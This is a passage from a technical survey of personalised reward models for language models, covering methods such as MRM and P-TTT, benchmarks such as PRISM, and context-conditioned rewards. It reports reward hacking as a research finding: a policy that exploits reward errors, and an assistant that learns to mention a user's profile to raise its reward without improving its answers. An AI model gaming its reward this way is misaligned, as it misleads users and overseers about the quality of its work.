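Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the weighted sum and return to gradient descent, but they train the initial weights, w₀. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), chooses w₀ by how well the weights work after a small adjustment to each user. This is meta-learning, in which a model learns from many tasks how to pick up a new one quickly. Here each user is a task, and training runs in two nested loops.

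The inner loop copies w₀ for one user and adjusts the copy with a gradient step on 10% of that user's comparisons:

w_u = w₀ − α · ∇L(w₀; the 10%)

The outer loop measures the loss of the adjusted weights on the other 90%, adds it up over a batch of users, and traces the errors back through the adjustment to improve the starting point:

w₀ ← w₀ − α′ · ∇ Σ L(w_u; the 90%)

Here α and α′ are step sizes. The outer loop updates the shared reward functions in the same way. When a new user arrives, only the inner loop runs.

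In the example with two functions, suppose w₀ weights brevity and detail at 0.5 each, so the model gives each answer an even chance. Ana chooses the short one. With α = 0.1, one gradient step changes her weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the predicted chance that she next picks a short answer rises to 60%. A second such choice raises it to 67%. If w₀ had been 0.1 and 0.9, the model would still have favoured the long answer after the first step. MRM therefore learns from other users both the functions and a starting point from which the first few steps help most.

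Using the same underlying language model as most of its competitors, MRM predicted 64.9% of choices by new PRISM users, compared with 64.2% for a shared reward model. Its headline figure of 65.2% comes from a version built on a newer language model, which the other trained methods did not use.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from personalisation. With only one reward function, a positive weight can scale the scores but not change their order, so all users get the same ranking. Cai and colleagues found that going from one function to two helped slightly and that adding more made no noticeable difference. Some of MRM's lead may therefore come from a training procedure that produces a better shared model. With so few functions, MRM needs little computation or storage for each user, just one gradient step and two stored weights.

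MRM also gives extra weight in the outer loop to users whose choices it predicts badly. This raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users from 37.2% to 37.9%. Chance alone could produce a figure this far below 50%, although Cai and colleagues take similar results for other methods as a sign that those methods struggle with unusual users. If the model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly, whoever the user, and each user had nine test comparisons, about the average in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, the worst-predicted tenth would average about 37%.

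### Past choices or writing samples in the prompt

A language model can also take in data about the user directly, with no separate code or weights. Cai and colleagues compared MRM with two such methods. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a small network to predict the next choice from numerical representations of earlier ones. In SynthesizeMe, a language model reasons about why the user made those choices and writes a description of the user, which goes into an LLM judge's prompt. The user could read and correct this description, but it is still the language model's interpretation of their choices.

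SynthesizeMe was so slow that Cai and colleagues tested it on only a quarter of each user's test data. They also left it out of their experiment that varied the number of comparisons, because the full set of examples did not fit into the prompt. In that experiment, GPO and VPL made better use of additional comparisons than the methods that fit separate parameters for each user.

A reasoning reward model writes out an analysis before it scores responses. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, trained one that uses samples of the user's own writing rather than past choices. It compares two responses with the samples on tone, phrasing and similar features, then scores how well each matches the user's style. One sample is enough, since providing three raised accuracy by at most 0.5 points.

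The labels in the training data come from who wrote each text, not from users' judgments. In each pair, the "chosen" text is either another text by the same author or a copy of the author's text with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The "rejected" text is by a different author or by a language model, sometimes one imitating the first author. Li and colleagues had a model with 72 billion parameters explain which text matched the author better and discarded explanations that contradicted the label. They fine-tuned a smaller model on the remaining explanations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. In that stage, an analysis earned 1 point if it scored the chosen text higher, 0 if it did not, and −1 if its format was invalid. The data covered 63 authors and about 17,200 pairs.

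Training raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy at identifying the right text from 77.6% to 93.8% on pairs from news articles, and from 75.8% to 94.6% on pairs from a collection of more personal writing. A Llama model ten times its size reached 94.3% on both without this training. The test covered only five authors, though none of them appeared in the training data.

These figures can't be compared with the 60–65% on PRISM, because recognising someone's style is a different task from predicting what they will like. A manager who writes two-line emails may still want a thorough answer to a legal question. PersRM-R1 suits requests such as "draft this email for me", where matching the user's style is probably a large part of the task. It needs no training for each new user, but it generates an analysis for every pair of responses, so using it to train an assistant, which involves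 many responses, takes a lot of compute.

### How much the methods gain on real choices

Lee et al. and Cai et al. each tested several methods on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated responses in their own conversations. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly for people not in the training data. The two studies used different underlying models and selections of users, so only figures in the same column are comparable. PAL represents each user as a mix of shared prototypes.

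| Reward model | Lee and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, no user data | 60.2 | 64.2 |
| VPL | 58.8 | 64.0 |
| LoRe | 59.7 | 63.1 |
| PAL | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| GPO | not tested | 64.2 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | not tested | 64.5 |
| VRF | 61.6 | not tested |
| MRM | not tested | 64.9 |

VPL and LoRe did slightly worse than the shared model in both studies, and PAL beat it in only one. The method each paper proposes made the clearest gains, of 1.4 and 0.7 points, and results varied by roughly half a point to a point between repetitions with different splits of the data. These results fit Rezk and colleagues' results on PRISM. With so few comparisons per person, the methods evidently have trouble learning much beyond the preferences people share.

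### From a score to a response

A developer can use a personalised reward to train the assistant. Kim and Kim write the objective with z in both the reward and the policy:

E[r(x, y | z)] − β · KL(π(y | x, z) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

This produces one assistant for all users, which receives z along with the prompt and can learn to answer differently for different users. The policy needs z, as the reward model does, because an assistant given only the prompt can't distinguish between two users who send the same prompt.

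Kim and Kim's experiments test only how well choices are predicted, as do those of Cai and colleagues. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this accuracy may not reflect how useful the resulting responses are. They also expect reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward, to be a greater danger with personalised rewards, because a reward function inferred from a few choices is more likely to contain errors.

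The alternative is best-of-N sampling, which avoids training the assistant further. The assistant writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them for this user, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The drawback is that the assistant has to generate N responses to every request.

Best-of-N also works only if one of the responses is what the user wants. In the 60/40 example, ordinary training produced an assistant that wrote long answers about 2% of the time. Eight responses from that assistant would have about a 15% chance (1 − 0.98⁸) of including a long one, so even a perfect reward model would usually have nothing suitable to pick for a user who wants detail.

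Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by asking GPT-5 mini for eight responses, each in a different style, such as "conversational and natural". The styles came from VRF's reward functions, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had named after reading comparisons by the users closest to each function. GPT-5.1 then used a profile of the user's background, values and preferences to compare each method's pick with the shared model's pick. VRF's picks did better than those of the other personalised methods, even for users with only three to five comparisons. The PRISM participants never saw these responses, so the result depends on GPT-5.1's guess about what they would have liked.

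## Do personalised reward models follow the user's preferences?

In the sensitivity test described earlier, Wang and colleagues reversed a user's past choices. Reward models that received those choices in their input (in-context learning) kept their original prediction in 85.95% of cases. The models were small, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters.

The models did use the comparisons. On UF-P-2, a benchmark with two artificial users, adding the comparisons raised the smaller model's accuracy on its training data from 48.44% to 97.06%. On examples it had not seen, its accuracy was only 53.3%, barely better than chance.

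Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. Each training example came with four comparisons drawn from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations, so hardly any two examples had the same four. A model could memorise that response A goes with a certain prompt and certain earlier questions, without using the labels that show which responses the user chose. It would then do very well in training and little better than chance afterwards.

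Explaining the labels to the model did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to compare the chosen and rejected responses and infer what the user favours. On UF-P-2, the share of predictions that changed after a reversal rose from 6.8% to 9.0%. On UF-P-4, which has four artificial users, it fell from 20.8% to 8.2%. Much larger models might use the labels better, but the study did not test any.

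### Writing the comparisons into weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy is Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), which adjusts some of a model's weights while the model is in use. For each user, P-TTT starts from the shared weights and temporarily changes a few matrices, one in every sixth layer, based on that user's comparisons.

The update for one comparison needs three vectors. The first, k⁺, holds the model's internal activations at the end of the chosen response, and k⁻ holds those at the end of the rejected one. The third, v, comes from the part of the model that turns activations into a score, and it points in the direction of a higher score. Each comparison changes the matrix W as follows:

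W ← W + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here η is the step size. When the model later scores a new response with activations k, the change moves its output along v by η · (k⁺ − k⁻) · k. The new response therefore gains reward if it resembles the response the user chose more than the one they rejected.

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, with k⁺ = (1, 0) and k⁻ = (0, 1), that η is 0.5, and that moving one unit along v adds one point to the score. A new response with activations (0.9, 0.1) gains 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 points, while one with activations (0.2, 0.8) loses 0.3. The comparison therefore raises the first response's score by 0.7 points relative to the second's. If the user had made the opposite choice, the first response's relative score would have fallen by the same amount.

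Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simplified model, reversing every label exactly reverses the effect of the user's history. The predicted preference changes only if that effect is larger than the lead given by the shared weights. With an effect of 0.7 points, if the shared weights put the first response 0.5 points ahead, the reversal changes its total lead from 1.2 to −0.2 and the prediction flips. If they put it 2 points ahead, its total lead only shrinks from 2.7 to 1.3.

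In the sensitivity test, P-TTT changed its prediction in 77.81% of cases, compared with 14.05% for in-context learning. Much of this result follows from the update rule, so accuracy on new prompts is better evidence that the model has learned what the user likes. The table gives this accuracy, in percent, for the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
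| Shared, no user data | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Past comparisons in the input | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| SPL | 52.7 | 58.8 | 50.2 |
| MRM | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

Across both model sizes, P-TTT beat the best competitor by an average of 3.94 points. Much of its success depends on the labels that mark which response the user chose. When Wang and colleagues kept the temporary weights but updated them to predict text rather than to separate chosen from rejected responses, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.1%. P-TTT was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as in-context learning, because the model does not have to process the comparisons again each time it scores a response.

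P-TTT was still wrong about a quarter of the time on UF-P-2, even though there are only two users and the model just has to work out which one it is dealing with.

### Whose choices the datasets contain

The users in UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 are the rule-based ones described earlier, whose preferences each depend on a single quality, such as honesty. These preferences are based on GPT-4's ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset. The same users appear in the training and test data, so these benchmarks do not test whether a method can adapt to new users.

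*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) has far more users, but they are artificial too. It uses 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Each simulated user is a random weighting of ten reward models and prefers the response with the highest weighted score. The setting α controls how much the users differ. If α is very small, almost all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so the users cluster around ten tastes. If it is large, the weights are more even and the users have similar preferences.

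Zollo and colleagues also tried the more common approach of simulating users by giving a model written descriptions of people, but these simulated users agreed with each other too much. A majority of them preferred the same response on close to 90% of prompts, compared with about half of prompts for the weighted reward models.

They do not claim that their simulated users behave like real people, but they did ask these users questions from American opinion surveys. The distribution of answers scored 0.839 for similarity to the public's, where 1 is a perfect match. This was higher than any language model scored in the study that introduced the test. But a simulated population can match the public without any of its members matching a real person. In the 60/40 example, a developer who labelled 60% of users "short" at random would reproduce the population's split exactly but learn nothing about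 any individual.

An assistant that improves after seeing a user's record has not necessarily learned the user's preferences. Zollo and colleagues showed an assistant some responses that a simulated user had liked least, but labelled them as the user's favourites. The assistant's own responses still suited that user better than those it wrote without examples, probably because the examples came from stronger models and were good by general standards. Correct labels helped more.

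Results on PersonalLLM also depend on how researchers use it. A shared reward model predicted 90.5% of choices in Lee and colleagues' version and 48.8% in Wang and colleagues'. Presumably the simulated users mostly agreed about the pairs in the first version and often disagreed in the second. The models also differed, but a personalised method clearly has much more room to improve on a shared model in the second version.

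PRISM contains first-person labels, meaning that real people rated the responses in their own conversations. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through a crowdwork site in late 2023. Participants described themselves and the behaviour they wanted from an AI, then held up to six conversations on subjects of their choice. In each conversation, they wrote an opening prompt, received responses from up to four of 21 language models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which offered two responses per turn.

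PRISM still has features that make personal taste hard to learn. To stop length from swaying the ratings, Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. But length was the leading cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' study, so PRISM leaves out a preference on which people differ widely. After the first turn, both responses come from the same model and are more alike. Two-thirds of the conversations were supposed to be about personal values or controversial subjects, which is not typical of everyday use. The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

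The choice of users can change how good a method looks. In Wang and colleagues' tests with artificial users, MRM, which learns a starting point for each user's weights, beat a shared model by 20 points on UF-P-2 and 9 on PersonalLLM. In Cai and colleagues' test on PRISM, which has real users, it led by 0.7 points. Artificial users do not guarantee large gains, since MRM gained only 1 point on UF-P-4. The benchmarks with artificial users don't show how P-TTT would do with real people, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on PRISM.

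### A benchmark made from personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* takes users' questions and histories from an existing dataset. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with criteria for what the user wants from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer with instructions to meet the criteria and another with instructions to avoid them. The benchmark labels the first "chosen" and the second "rejected", although no user compared the two.

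Five annotators then rated every answer from 1 to 5. For how well they met the personal criteria, the chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9, depending on the subject area, and the rejected answers averaged 1.4 to 1.5. The researchers had 156 pairs revised after annotators complained, and 26 pairs needed a second round. The annotators were third parties, so their ratings show that the chosen answers follow the criteria, but not that the users would prefer them.

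The rejected answers in *Personalized RewardBench* were good, but they scored about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than the chosen ones on factuality, relevance and helpfulness in every subject area. The paper's conclusion that the paired answers are equally good apart from the personal criteria is therefore not quite right, and a reward model can identify some of the chosen answers by their general quality.

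The most accurate reward model was Gemini 3 Flash itself, which picked the chosen answer in 72% to 76% of pairs. In the main test, the ready-made reward models received only the question and the two answers, not the user's history. Their scores therefore show how well a general judge can do without that history, and 76% is quite high under that condition. The paper instead presents the result as a sign that reward models struggle with personalisation.

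The researchers also trained several personalised reward models, which scored between 49% and 68%. GPO and VPL beat a shared model with the same training by 6 to 10 points in two of the three subject areas and did slightly worse in the third. Those gains may well come from information about the user. But the dataset has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt methods that normally learn from several choices by the same person.

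### Better rankings don't always mean better writing

The title-writing test showed that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily lead to better writing. Rezk and colleagues also tested the score that steers the writing, which adds the reward to the assistant's own score for each possible next word. They measured how often this combined score favours the response the user chose and compared that with the reward model's ordinary accuracy.

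On a dataset of summaries with artificial style preferences, the two measures ranked the personalisation methods quite differently. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the assistant. If there are no ties, the two measures put only 54% to 66% of pairs of methods in the same order. On PRISM, VPL's ordinary accuracy was almost 10 points lower than a shared reward model's. When each was combined with the assistant, VPL favoured the user's choice in 64% to 66% of cases and the shared model in 65%.

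Ordinary accuracy was no better at predicting the quality of the text. In the title-writing test, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the overlap with the real titles was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.15. Rezk and colleagues took the rejected title in each pair from a different researcher's paper on a similar subject, so a reward model could often find the right title by matching it to the abstract, which may partly explain the result. Shared reward models reached 85% accuracy without any information about the author's taste.

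The steering also had little effect. With the 7-billion-parameter assistant, the unsteered titles scored 45.5 for overlap and the best steered ones 46.0. When the reward barely changes the text, the benefit of a better reward model is hard to detect. Putting suitable worked examples in the assistant's prompt, without a reward model, raised the score to 48.9. This simpler method beat reward steering only for assistants with at least 3 billion parameters.

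*Personalized RewardBench* reports a more encouraging result. Accuracy on this benchmark correlated more closely than accuracy on earlier ones with how well reward models selected the best of several responses or trained an assistant. The two findings are compatible. *Personalized RewardBench* used the same criteria to build its pairs and to judge the final responses, so some agreement was likely. Rezk and colleagues compared the output with text the person had actually written. They also used reward models to score unfinished text, although these models usually learn from complete responses.

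### Tests with real people

Artificial users could still be useful if they teach a model to work out a new user's tastes from a few choices. The real user would then supply information about their own tastes when using the assistant. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from robotics, where engineers train robots in many varied simulations to prepare them for the real world.

They produced over a million artificial preferences. For general questions, they had a language model expand combinations of age, region and gender into 1,500 descriptions of people. To get responses that differed in substance, they first asked for several viewpoints on a question, then for an answer from each. For someone who wants to learn to cook, one viewpoint might be to watch videos and another to take a class.

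The first descriptions were too vague to produce consistent choices. If a description did not mention diet, the labelling model might favour vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. Singh and colleagues therefore had a model pick such preferences at random once and add them to the description, so that later choices would agree. This reduced the average uncertainty about a choice from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. A coin toss has 0.69. They also presented each pair in both orders and discarded it if the order changed the label.

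Singh and colleagues used these preferences to train a 3-billion-parameter assistant that reads a user's comparisons before it answers. They tested it on 50 people, who first made some choices between responses and later judged new responses to 11 questions. Participants preferred the personalised response to the original assistant's in 68.2% of comparisons, and to that of an assistant trained to imitate responses from the artificial data in 72.3%.

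This is good evidence that training on artificial users can produce an assistant that real people like, but it is less clear that they liked it because it had adapted to them. In tests with artificial users, ordinary preference training that treated everyone alike produced an assistant that beat the original in 72.4% of comparisons, and the personalised assistant beat the original in 82.6%. The 50 people never compared these two trained assistants. The artificial users did benefit from the personal information, since the personalised assistant's win rate rose from 65.7% after seeing one choice to 82.6% after eight. With only one choice, it did worse than the assistant that treated everyone alike.

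*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which introduced PReF, similarly reports that real users preferred PReF's personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. Here too, a comparison with the default can't show whether users preferred the responses because they were personalised.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the more informative comparison. They invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries talked with four assistants without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model trained on everyone's PRISM choices together. The third, the personalised version, was trained on those choices with a learned code for each participant at the start of every prompt. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the participant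 in its prompt.

Participants clearly preferred both versions trained on PRISM to the other two assistants. But the personal codes were only marginally better than training on everyone's choices together.

A few choices between 50-word responses give little to learn from, and people's tastes may have changed in two years. Richer and more recent data might make the personal codes more useful. Kirk and colleagues also point out that training on everyone's choices can adapt an assistant to individuals indirectly, because people who ask similar questions may want similar answers. An assistant can learn this pattern without knowing who is asking.

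## Does telling the reward model the user's goals and situation help?

A few past choices contain little information about a user, but one sentence can contain a lot. "I have an exam in an hour" would probably settle the 60/40 example at once. A context-conditioned reward model takes in such a sentence along with the prompt and the response:

r(x, y | c)

Here c is written text, such as a goal, a profile of the user or a *system prompt* (the instructions a company puts before every conversation with its assistant). The training loss is the same as for a reward model that learns from past choices, except that c replaces z. A new user needs no record of past choices, and anyone can read c and correct it.

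### Choosing the context and judging within it

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the error of such a reward into two parts. They assume that a user has an intent which the prompt expresses only partly, so anyone who compares two responses has to guess the rest. Let Δ_c be the true lead of response A over response B in context c, and let Δ̂_c be the reward model's estimate of that lead. If the user's real context is c but the reward model works with ĉ, then

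|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The term |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| is the error the model would make even with the right context. The term |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ| is how much its estimate shifts because the context is wrong.

One prompt in their data is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A covers vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza, while response B covers sales and supply chains. A is better for a student writing for a nutrition class, and B for one preparing for a business competition.

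Suppose, using invented numbers, that essay A leads by 2 points for the nutrition student and trails by 2 for the business student, and that the reward model estimates these leads as 1.5 and −1. For the nutrition student, a model given the right context is off by 0.5 points and predicts an 82% chance that the student chooses A. If it is given the business context by mistake, it is off by 3 points and the predicted chance falls to 27%. With no context and equal numbers of both students, A's average lead is zero, so even a perfect reward model would score the two essays equally.

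A more specific context leaves less to judge but is harder to obtain. In the extreme case, the context could be "the preferred response is A", which would make judging trivial but require whoever wrote it to already know the answer. Pitis and colleagues suggest that if models judge well within a stated context, annotators' time may be better spent writing contexts than comparing responses.

### Teaching models to follow a written context

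In 2024, most open language models had been trained with only a generic system message, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and adapted poorly to others. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, took about 66,000 requests and had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages for each, and a response to suit each message. For a question about comparing two strings in Python, one message described a reader who knew basic programming and wanted several solutions. The researchers started with 107 handwritten values, which GPT-4 Turbo expanded to almost 800,000.

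The researchers made preference pairs by marking the response written for one system message as chosen and a response written for another as rejected. Both responses may be good, so the reward model has to use the system message to determine which one fits. They trained a reward model on these pairs and an assistant, Janus, to imitate the responses. Human evaluators rated Janus, a 7-billion-parameter model, as at least equal to GPT-4 in 66.4% of comparisons on requests with new system messages.

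The evaluators used scoring criteria that a language model helped write, so they measured how well Janus followed the messages, not whether any user was happy. Janus also slightly outperformed Llama 3 8B Instruct on tests of general helpfulness, so some of its success may come from imitating GPT-4 Turbo's good answers.

Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to build a similar dataset in which every context has a counterpart that reverses the preference, so a reward model that ignores the context can't do better than 50%. Each context is either a criterion ("uses a formal tone") or a scenario, like the two students above. They also tested five invented user profiles, applying each one to all the prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

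| Reward model | No context | Criterion | Scenario | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| The same model, trained on these contexts | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 73.8 |

Accuracy falls as the context becomes less explicit about what the response should contain. A criterion nearly describes the right answer, but with a profile, the model has to infer what the user would want from the request. Even GPT-4 Turbo matched only 73.8% of its own labels for the profiles when it scored the responses one at a time. The trained model's results are inflated because its training and test contexts came from the same process.

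Some reward models ignore the context. Pitis and colleagues told reward models to look for bad examples and give poor responses higher ratings, which should have sharply reduced their agreement with the original labels. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's agreement barely changed, from 88.3% to 86.5%, while the 70-billion-parameter version's fell from 91.6% to 30.8%.

### Newer reward models still miss what the prompt asks for

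*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on a benchmark where the prompt itself contains the context. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt designed to make that response the only suitable one. For a task about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

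The best model scored the intended response higher in 70.0% of pairs. The best accuracy at picking it out of all four responses was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Best-of-N sampling with these reward models would therefore often show the user a response written for somebody else, even though the prompt described what the user needed.

Rewording the prompt also changed the rankings. The most accurate conventional reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, ranked the four responses the same way across three versions of a prompt in 58% of cases. A 235-billion-parameter language model that wrote out a full ranking was about as accurate, but its rankings were consistent in only 16% of cases. So a reward model may score the same responses differently when two users describe the same need in different words, and using a larger model won't necessarily fix this.

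Language models wrote the prompts and responses in RMGAP, and Zhou and Li inspected a random fifth of the tasks by hand. They note that the benchmark covers style but not the user's background or culture. It therefore tests whether a reward model can read a request closely, which is only part of understanding a user's situation.

### Who wrote the context?

A reward model can follow the context c perfectly and still reward the wrong thing if the context is wrong. Another experiment by Pitis and colleagues shows how much it matters who writes the context. They took 1,000 real choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The visitors had not described their situations, so GPT-4 wrote a context for each prompt. In one version it saw only the prompt and the two answers, and in the other it also saw which answer the visitor had chosen.

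| Reward model | No context | Context invented without the choice | Context written after seeing the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trained on contexts | 77.2% | 78.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 77.1% | 85.8% |

The context in the last column could give away the answer, so the result isn't realistic. But it shows that these reward models can make good use of a context that contains information about the visitor. An invented context adds no information about the visitor beyond what the prompt reveals. It can make that information easier to use, though, which probably explains GPT-4 Turbo's 5-point gain.

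A company's system prompt can give the reward model a description of what a product is for and who typically uses it. This can help. When Pitis and colleagues wrote one context for each category of two public preference collections, much as a company might for its product, their trained model's accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9% on one and from 83.8% to 87.1% on the other. But everyone who uses the product gets the same system prompt, so it doesn't show whether a particular user is hurried or patient. It also reflects the company's wishes, which may differ from the user's. If a homework service instructs its assistant, perhaps for good reason, never to give the answer outright, a reward conditioned on that instruction will penalise the answer some students want.

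Only the user can directly report a private goal, a budget or an illness. But a context written by the user contains only what they thought to mention, and in Kempermann and colleagues' study that was not enough to close the safety gap. People may also describe themselves in ways that don't match their choices.

A language model can also write a profile from a user's past choices, as SynthesizeMe does. With profiles written from 32 choices by each of the five artificial users, Pitis and colleagues' trained model reached 76.2% accuracy, close to the 80.3% it reached with the original profiles.

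### How well a profile predicts a person

Language models predict choices much less accurately when the people and choices are real than when they are invented. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave language models a description of a person and asked which of two answers that person had preferred or given. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, was right in 72.8% of cases on PRISM and 63.5% on OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions. It reached 94.6% on a set of Reddit posts, but one of the two answers there restated facts from the profile, so the task was closer to reading comprehension.

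People predicted the answers about as well as GPT-4 did. On 300 of the survey questions, the majority vote of three crowdworkers who read the profile matched the person's own answer in 63.3% of cases, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. Dong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to *persona sparsity*, meaning that a profile often has no bearing on the question, as when it says that someone is a doctor and the question is what they like to drink.

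To remedy this, they had the judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and trusted only judgments rated at least 80. On the 300 questions, GPT-4 was right in 79.2% of the judgments that met this threshold, and the crowdworkers in 71.4%. Only 48 of GPT-4's judgments and about 42 of the crowdworkers' met it, so the difference in accuracy could be chance. A developer who used the threshold to label training data would also have to discard about five questions in six.

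High certainty doesn't necessarily come from the profile either. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with only the person's religion left in the profile. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on all questions and on those it was certain about, with the number of certain cases in brackets.

| | Full profile | Religion only |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, all questions | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| PRISM, certain | 90.8% (120) | 88.0% (92) |
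| OpinionQA, all questions | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| OpinionQA, certain | 80.4% (480) | 40.0% (10) |

On PRISM, the rest of the profile made no difference to overall accuracy. Dong and colleagues explain that one response was often so much better than the other that the profile hardly mattered. The threshold therefore mostly selected pairs with an obvious winner. On OpinionQA, where no answer is better or worse than another, the full profile did help, and GPT-4 was rarely certain without it.

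These models are old, and much longer profiles, a possible remedy for persona sparsity, hardly improved accuracy in Peng and colleagues' study. Irrelevant statements in a long profile can also lower accuracy. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six reward models and LLM judges profiles with about 200 statements of a person's values, based on answers to the World Values Survey, plus four statements about preferred style. With the full profile, the best model chose the right response less than 75% of the time, whereas accuracy exceeded 99% with only the relevant statements.

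The 99% largely reflects the study's design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. The drop is still informative, since the full profile includes the same relevant statements. In *Personalized RewardBench*, profiles made standard reward models less accurate even though the benchmark had narrowed each profile to the ten past questions closest to the current one. Selecting relevant information is evidently difficult in itself.

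When one response matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, Ghate and colleagues' models favoured the style match by about 33 percentage points. The bias remained when the profile contained equal numbers of statements about values and style. Without a profile, all six models favoured secular answers, and most favoured long ones. A reward model that fails to use the relevant part of a profile is likely to revert to these defaults. The user may then get an answer that matches their preferred style but reflects someone else's values.

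### Mentioning the profile instead of using it

Training an assistant on a context-conditioned reward can make this superficiality worse. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant with a standard Bradley-Terry reward model that received the user's profile. The assistant learned to add a short note after its answer naming the user's traits. These notes raised the reward considerably but did little to improve the answers.

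If the preferred responses in the training data tend to mention the user's profile, a reward model may learn to reward those mentions, which are much easier to detect than whether a response suits the user. For example, if a nurse who works nights asks for a dinner recipe, a useful answer might suggest a dish that reheats well at three in the morning. A superficial answer gives a standard recipe and calls it perfect for a busy night-shift nurse.

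The sensitivity test would not expose this fault. Replacing the nurse's profile with a teacher's will shift the reward towards the response that mentions teaching, as the test requires, even though that response gets credit for repeating information about the user.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the single score with a reward model that first writes a critique, then rates the response from −5 to +5 on helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. The personalisation score is supposed to penalise irrelevant or mechanical references to the profile, and the naturalness score penalises stilted writing. The final reward is a weighted sum of the three scores.

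The critique also guides the training. The assistant answers a question, reads the critique and rewrites its answer, and the reward model scores both versions. The training data include all the original answers and half of the rewritten ones, chosen at random. Because the assistant saw the critique before rewriting, the algorithm corrects for how likely it would be to write the second version without that help, and limits the correction to keep training stable. This lets the assistant learn from a specific improvement that it might not have found by trial and error.

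Zhu and colleagues compared the trained assistants with GPT-4o on 300 questions paired with profiles, adjusting for answer length. At 7 billion parameters, the assistant trained with the new method won 64.1% of comparisons, and the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning won 53.1%. At 14 billion, the figures were 76.8% and 65.2%.

These win rates don't directly measure how often the assistants still mentioned a profile without using it. GPT-4.1 picked the winners, GPT-4o rated the responses behind the training pairs, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques the reward model learned from. If these related models judge personalisation by similar standards, the assistant will have learned those standards. Three human experts agreed well with GPT-4.1's verdicts (κ = 0.71), which makes a serious misjudgment less likely, but they were also judging on behalf of someone else.

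### Combining a profile with records of behaviour

Data on what the user has done can reduce reliance on a written profile. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds such data for agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as search. An agent planning a day in Tokyo, for example, might build the trip around museums for one user and anime for another.

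Zhang and colleagues' preference model turns the user's profile into a list of numbers and learns more about the user from a record of which items each user has interacted with. People often choose things because they are popular, so the model has one part for personal interest and another for conformity. The interest part gives more weight to choices of less popular items, which presumably reveal more about individual taste. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not cleanly separate the two motives.

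During training, the agent receives one reward for the general quality of its work and another for its fit with the user. The algorithm puts the second reward on a scale suited to each user:

personal advantage = (reward − baseline) / the user's usual spread

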